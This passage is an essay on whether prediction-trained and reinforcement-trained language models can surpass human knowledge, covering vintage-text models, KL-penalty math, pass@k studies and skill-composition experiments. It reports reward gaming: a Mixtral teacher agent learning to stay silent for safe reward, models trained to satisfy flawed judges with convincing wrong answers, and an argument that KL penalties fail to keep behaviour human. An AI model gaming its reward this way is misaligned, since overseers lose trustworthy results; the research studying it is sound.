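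Training also doesn't determine what a model does when it is asked for an outcome that no record contains, just as it doesn't for the rule-breaking strings that Reizinger and colleagues used. For example, no game between ordinary players has the heading "White defeats Stockfish at full strength", so Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for the probability of any moves following that heading. The model might extrapolate sensibly from wins over weaker opponents, or it might produce an ordinary game that ends in an implausible win.

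In science, the available examples can be misleading as well as rare. A text headed "The first complete cure for Alzheimer's disease", like Millidge's textbook from 2050, would most likely be a novel, a hoax or hopeful speculation. Chess records avoid this problem because they reliably show who won.

### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can test whether a model goes beyond what the authors it learned from knew by training it only on text from before a certain date, then checking whether it can make later discoveries. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) propose this test for talkie, their 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. Possible targets include Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether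 a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* reports no result for such discoveries.

It does report a test with Python, a programming language that didn't exist until decades after 1930. The researchers showed their models a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved some of the problems, and larger models gradually did better. But every correct program was either a simple one-line solution or a small change to an example. In one case, the model was shown a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

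Nobody who wrote the training text could write Python, so the model did something that none of them had done. But the prompt contained examples of Python, and a careful reader in 1930 could probably have changed the sign too. The result shows that the model can apply an old idea, reversing an operation, to an unfamiliar notation, but not that it can discover something new.

Earlier work used old text for a different purpose. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model about as capable as GPT-2 that was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. Its developers wanted to reproduce the style of the period, which modern models imitate poorly. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. They measured how surprising the model found short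 descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Models trained on old text found events after their cutoff dates more surprising, while a modern Llama model's surprise varied much less with the date of the event. This suggests that the cutoffs largely kept out later knowledge. It is little evidence about whether such models can make discoveries, because nobody in 1913 could have predicted most later events and some descriptions contain words that didn't exist yet.

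Discovery tests are hard to interpret partly because later knowledge gets into the training text, for instance through a modern introduction to an old book. Despite filtering, information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War reached talkie. If it described a helicopter convincingly, researchers would have to rule out that its training text had mentioned one.

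This problem also affects GPT-1900, a project that trains a model with 3.3 billion parameters on old text to test its reasoning about physics. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so the developers also made a stricter version. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, describes the foundation for the project's physics models, which learned from physics texts written before 1905. These few years matter because Max Planck introduced quanta of energy in 1900, and Hendrik Lorentz published the equations at the centre of special relativity in 1904. The stricter version is also trained with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, so its success wouldn't show what prediction alone can do.

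These models are also weak. The model trained by Luo and colleagues correctly answered 27.9% of a set of harder school science questions, close to random guessing, since most of the questions have four options. On the same questions, talkie scored 35.6% and Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 51.6%. Old text is scarce and full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on standard machine transcriptions gave a model only 30% of the benefit of training on human ones, for the same amount of computation. If a model that struggles with school science fails to discover relativity, we can't infer whether larger text predictors are limited to human level.

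General relativity may also be unusually hard for a predictor to discover. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes an argument by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. A learning program changes its model of the world when its predictions are wrong, but Newton's theory had almost no detectable errors. The main exception was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which some astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks a program trained to reduce errors would have explained the drift the same way. He accepts that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but doubts it could come up with those assumptions.

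Comparing Kepler's discovery with Einstein's supports part of this argument. Finding the ellipse would have noticeably improved a model's predictions of Brahe's tables, whereas a small correction to Newton's formula would have improved its predictions of Mercury's orbit almost as much as a new theory of space and time. But many discoveries are more like Kepler's than Einstein's, and a model that failed to discover relativity could still make them.

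None of these tests settles whether prediction training alone can take a model beyond all human knowledge. A fairer test would use many ordinary findings instead of a few famous ones. Researchers could take experiments published in the five years after a model's cutoff and write two versions of each result, the real one and a plausible alternative, in the language of the period. They would then check which version the model assigned the higher probability, given the introduction and methods. Predictions published before the experiments could show what scientists of the time expected. If larger models increasingly favoured the real results where most of those scientists had been wrong, and a search of the training text found no leaks, the models would have learned something from the text that its authors had not.

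## Whether reinforcement learning removes a human ceiling

Prediction training penalizes a model for writing a better answer than the human author did, while reinforcement learning rewards the better answer. Current assistants have had both kinds of training, so they might exceed human ability even if pure predictors can't.

### What the reward changes

Suppose a model samples eight solutions to a mathematics problem. A program compares each final answer with the right one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In GRPO, a common training method, a solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training adjusts the model's weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The model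 then writes new solutions with its changed weights, and the cycle repeats.

When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model reached it through a strange proof or a textbook one. Unlike in prediction training, the model also continues from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, so learning to notice and repair those mistakes can earn it more reward.

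But if all eight solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So at first, what it can learn from rewards depends on what it learned from human text.

### The best result under a penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, to keep the text readable and the behaviour familiar. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ base model)

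where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, π(y) the new model's probability and R(y) the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the best π, the derivative for every answer is zero:

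R(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Suppose the base model is right 1% of the time, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. Training also applies a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The model that best balances reward against this penalty is right 7% of the time with β = 0.5, 60% with β = 0.2, and 99.6% with β = 0.1. If the base model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, it stays at zero no matter how large the reward is.

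*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior. The "White wins" heading in the chess example also applied Bayes' rule, but raised the brilliant move's probability only from 0.1% to 0.17%. If the reward for a move is the share of games it wins, and β = 0.02, the formula raises that probability to 99.9%. The heading leads the model to predict a typical winning game, which usually contains ordinary moves, while the reward favours whichever move wins most often. The reward also comes from games actually played, so the model doesn't need to infer from old records how well an unfamiliar move works.

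The formula describes the best possible result, which training may not reach. If a model plays the brilliant move only once in 1,000 games, training may include too few wins from that move for the model to learn from them.

### A small divergence can hide a large change

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly once in a million attempts. We replace it with a model that gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions as before. Each of them is now a million times as likely, so the divergence is

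ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats

Spread over a 1,000-token answer, this divergence is 0.014 nats per token, roughly a tenth of Chinchilla's estimated gap above the floor. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, the gain in reward exceeds the penalty whenever β is below about 0.07. A model can therefore stay close to its base by this measure and still reliably do things that the base almost never does.

The 13.8 nats equal the 20 bits a user would have to put into a prompt to single out one continuation in a million. The user may not know which 20 bits to write, but a checker can provide them by rejecting wrong answers.

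*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the penalty for diverging from the base model keeps a model's behaviour human. One reason for doubt is that prediction training and the penalty use divergences that run in different directions. Prediction training pushes the base model to give probability to whatever people do, and the penalty pushes the new model to do only things to which the base model gives probability. Neither rules out behaviour that no person would show. If people never do something and the base model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, this adds only 0.001 nats to the base model's loss. A new model can then do it every time and diverge from the base model by only 6.9 nats, although its divergence from people is infinite.

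A good imitator can't know how people would act in situations it has never seen, so it has to leave different possibilities open. Cohen and colleagues proved a result about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. For each explanation of how people behave, another fits the data so far equally well but switches to maximizing reward when some new kind of event happens. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 more bits of program, the imitator gives the second explanation about a millionth of the weight of the first, and an agent can adopt the switch with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 13.8 nats. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

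In an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, the agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total divergence from the base model over a 256-token conversation was capped at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the scoring program rated as neutral, giving the agent a safe half-reward each time. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which the base model also predicted continued silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but with less success.

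The researchers thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

The silent teacher behaved outside the human range but was no more capable, so the experiment is evidence about behaviour rather than superhuman ability. The experiment also limits Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about imitation learners, since they were considering models that only imitate. The ideal imitator can't be built, and the researchers say today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. Some developers leave out the penalty, so it can't keep their models' behaviour human.

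### Whether reward teaches anything new

The main evidence that reward only reshuffles what a base model can do comes from tests with many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@1 is 0.1%, but its pass@1,024 is

1 − 0.999^1,024 = 64%

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate run, the share of training problems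 solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 10% | 45% |
| Average, 1,024 attempts | 82% | 50% |

Training has strengthened the approach that works on problem A and removed the rare approach that problem B needs. The model is much more useful, but it can solve fewer problems.

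For two competition problems, Yue and colleagues also calculated how likely a base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them about as likely as the base model's own most probable solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

Some of the correct answers in these results may be lucky guesses. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition used in the tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random is right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts (its pass@1,024). Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small,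 but the programming results show the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck.

If the finding holds generally, reinforcement learning is limited by what the base model can produce in a very large number of attempts, not by human ability. Those attempts might include things that no person has done.

### Longer training and longer answers

One reply is that the models hadn't been trained for long enough. ProRL's developers reported in 2025 that their recipe for much longer reward training enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) cites that report but found little sign of such an effect in 20 published models, including the later ProRL v2.

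Yang divided each model's improvement into three parts. The first comes from the model finishing more answers within the length limit, and the second from more of its finished answers being right. The third, which Yang calls reach, comes from solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the problems for which the reverse is true. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. About five of these successes (3.5%) held up when Yang drew new samples or read the solutions.

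Under tight length limits, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change after reinforcement learning. In one comparison on selected problems, the trained models scored 68% and the original models scored 44%, but the original models scored 80% when they could write much longer answers. For ProRL v2 on physics, at the length limit used in its training, finishing answers accounted for the whole gain.

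These results don't compare reward training with pure prediction, because all 20 models started from ones that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, most of them by copying a stronger model. Yang also chose the main physics set from problems that another such model could sometimes solve. This left less room for gains in reach, but Yang used a larger set without this restriction as a check.

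Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, started from a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only 4% of tokens, yet the base model's score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, alone raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

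So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, and part of the improvement came from little more than changing how the solution began. But the solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the 4% that came from the trained model amounted to about 250 decisions. A master's help with one move in 25 may also make a weak chess player play much better, and the master would deserve some credit for that. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, which supports the finding that reward training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

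### Combining old skills

Another reply is that pass@k hides new skills when the test problems are too easy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it, and taught a model each function separately. They then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the result of another. The model learned to apply combinations it had never seen, including ones longer than the pairs it had practised. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

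The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model needed to know the game's basic operations, but it didn't need rewards for playing it. A blog summary of an earlier version of the work, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), gives the pass@k results. The base model caught up with the trained model on single functions as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model kept a large lead on combinations of three or more.

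The earlier arithmetic for 20-step problems suggests why. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so its pass@1,024 is about 0.1%. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. The base model could in principle have produced the whole solution, but in practice nobody would have seen it do so.

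Rewarding 20-step problems from the start would rarely work, because the model would almost never solve one, but training on short combinations can help with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one was needed for the next. Compared with training on single problems, training on these pairs raised four models' accuracy on chains of three by 10 to 29 percentage points. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown. After reward training, models solved larger problems and wrote expressions with structures that were not in the training data, but some lopsided structures remained difficult.

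In other experiments, reward training extended models' abilities under narrower conditions. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems. A model that had seen examples of two-part chains before reward training learned to solve chains of three to five parts. When it had seen only the separate parts, reward training on the same chains brought no improvement. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training on two separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models almost always failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

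Part of the disagreement comes from what the models practised. *OMEGA* rewarded the skills separately, an approach that also failed in the string experiments. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that practising single skills may not be enough, and that practising combinations also improves the single skills. This difference doesn't explain *Select and Improve*, where the model practised combinations and still learned nothing. Perhaps its base model never produced a successful combination.

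### How many successes a model needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much depends on those early successes. They trained small models on millions of text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the best choice is to try the hammer, and the researchers controlled how often the training games showed that choice.

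When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, most models learned the switch from reward. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, no model learned the switch in any of 90 training runs. Training in these runs reduced the small probability the base model gave the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards. But with four to eight times as much training, models learned the switch in 15 of 20 runs when the hammer appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

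Whether a run learned the rare action depended mainly on the expected number of groups of attempts with at least one success using it. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning the action, and about 80 gave a 90% chance. If the same threshold held for a language model that writes 16 solutions per problem, the model would need to write about 35,000 solutions for an even chance of learning an approach that works once in 1,000 attempts, and about 35 million for one that works once in a million. The threshold probably differs for large models, since it changed with training method and model size in these experiments, where the largest model had 85 million parameters. Still, the results suggest that many of the limits found so far come from training with too few attempts.

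The models also learned more than the actions they had tried. A run usually learned to switch tools in all nine test situations or in none. In one case, the probability of switching rose by 93 percentage points in a situation where the model had never tried the new tool during training. The reward had taught it the general rule to try something else after repeated failure. Reward training could therefore take a model beyond the base model's repertoire by strengthening a rule on problems where the rule sometimes works, so that the model applies it where the base model never would.

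Developers can also change how many attempts they sample for each problem. *BroRL* (2025) argues for sampling far more, and in its simulations this prevented correct answers from losing probability. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups of attempts per problem did worse when the total number of attempts stayed the same, because there were fewer groups. The two results are compatible if developers increase the total.

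### What a discovery says about prediction

When a reward-trained system proves something that no mathematician had proved, the proof refutes the claim that every system built from human text must stay at human level. It is much weaker evidence about whether text predictors must stay at that level.

Suppose a base model would find a certain proof once in 10 million attempts, and reward training raises this to once in 1,000. If the developers let the trained model try 5,000 times and have a program check each proof, they have a 99.3% chance of finding a correct one. Under the same conditions, the base model would have a 0.05% chance. A proof found by the trained model would therefore depend on the knowledge gained from prediction, the practice with rewards, thousands of attempts and a reliable checker. If the base model found the proof within 5,000 attempts, that would be good evidence about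 what a model can learn from prediction alone.

Developers increasingly train base models on text written by other models, some of which were trained with reinforcement learning. A new base model may then predict reasoning that no person wrote, in which case its success wouldn't show what can be learned from human text alone.

A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so people only have to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Readers can miss errors in a proof written in ordinary prose, so a collection of such proofs is only as reliable as the mathematicians who checked them.

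### The limits of the judge

Millidge describes reinforcement learning as repeated prediction training in which each round selects better text for the next. This answers his own objection that no superintelligent text exists to learn from. He thinks the process stops where the judge can no longer tell which answers are better, but he expects it to lead to superintelligence in areas where we can judge perfectly.

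In reinforcement learning, the judge doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. Anyone can check the factors in Yudkowsky's list by multiplying them. It is also easier to check a program or formal proof than to write one, and easier to see who won a game than to win it. There is no such easy check for a new theory of history, or for advice whose results appear only after 20 years.

Suppose 1% of a base model's answers are right, another 2% are wrong but convincing, and a flawed judge accepts both kinds. Both earn the same reward, so by the formula for the optimum, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. If the model ends up writing only answers that the judge accepts, it scores 100%, but two thirds of its answers are wrong. More training can't correct this. If the judge is a person who rejects correct answers that are too hard to follow, training on that person's judgments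 brings back a human ceiling.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers could see the problem only because they had a better test than the one used for the reward.

Gains from checkable tasks might still spread to others. Yang's results provide some evidence of this, because the models had trained mostly on mathematics but also improved at physics. In the 16 models whose starting versions usually finished their answers, greater reliability added about 3 percentage points on average. But physics problems have definite answers and use a lot of mathematics, and the transfer from strings to Countdown was also between two tasks that a program can check. We can't tell from either result whether getting better at proofs also makes a model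 better at choosing a research question or judging a political argument.

Byrnes attributes most of language models' ability to imitation. In an online discussion, he said a model could learn from the diaries of 1,000 students to write like someone who has studied category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, for a month, but he didn't think it would learn to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet. To keep inventing such fields without human help, a system would have to change its weights repeatedly, and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this requires a standard of success outside the model, because errors would otherwise accumulate.

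A participant objected that reward training makes up a growing share of total training, so evidence from older models should count for less. Another suggested that a model could judge its new ideas by values it already had, much as people do. Byrnes replied that the influence of human text would fade as the new learning accumulated. He and the optimists about reward training therefore agree that a system trained long enough on results would no longer be limited by human ability, but they disagree about whether language models can reach that point.

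### What would settle it

Researchers could take a base model trained only on human text and use reinforcement learning to train it on problems whose answers a program can check and the model can't guess. They would choose problems with a known number of steps and keep the longest ones for testing. If the trained model solved long problems that the base model couldn't solve in any feasible number of attempts, reinforcement learning would have expanded what the model can do in practice.

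Sampling alone can't measure a success rate of one in a billion, but there is an indirect way. For each correct answer the trained model writes, researchers can calculate

weight = (base model's probability of the answer) / (trained model's probability of the answer)

Averaging these weights over all the trained model's attempts, with wrong answers counted as zero, estimates how often the base model would have produced correct answers. If the trained model is right half the time and each correct answer has a weight of one in a billion, the base model would have produced a correct answer about once in 2 billion attempts. The estimate leaves out correct answers that the trained model never writes, and a few answers with large weights can dominate it. Even so, it would give a numerical measure of how far a solution was "already in" the base model.

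To test for a human ceiling, the same comparison would have to include problems that experts had tried and failed to solve. The base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning would get the same checker and the same amount of computation. If both solved some of these problems, training on prediction had already produced a model that could surpass the experts on them, and if only the second model did, its success was due to reinforcement learning.

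Researchers would also need to test models on tasks that had no checker during training. They could reward a model only for mathematics and programming, then ask it to forecast the results of experiments that nobody had yet run. They could later score the forecasts against the actual results, so human judgment would not limit the scores. If the model's forecasts were better than those of both the base model and scientists in the field, the gains would have spread well beyond mathematics and programming.
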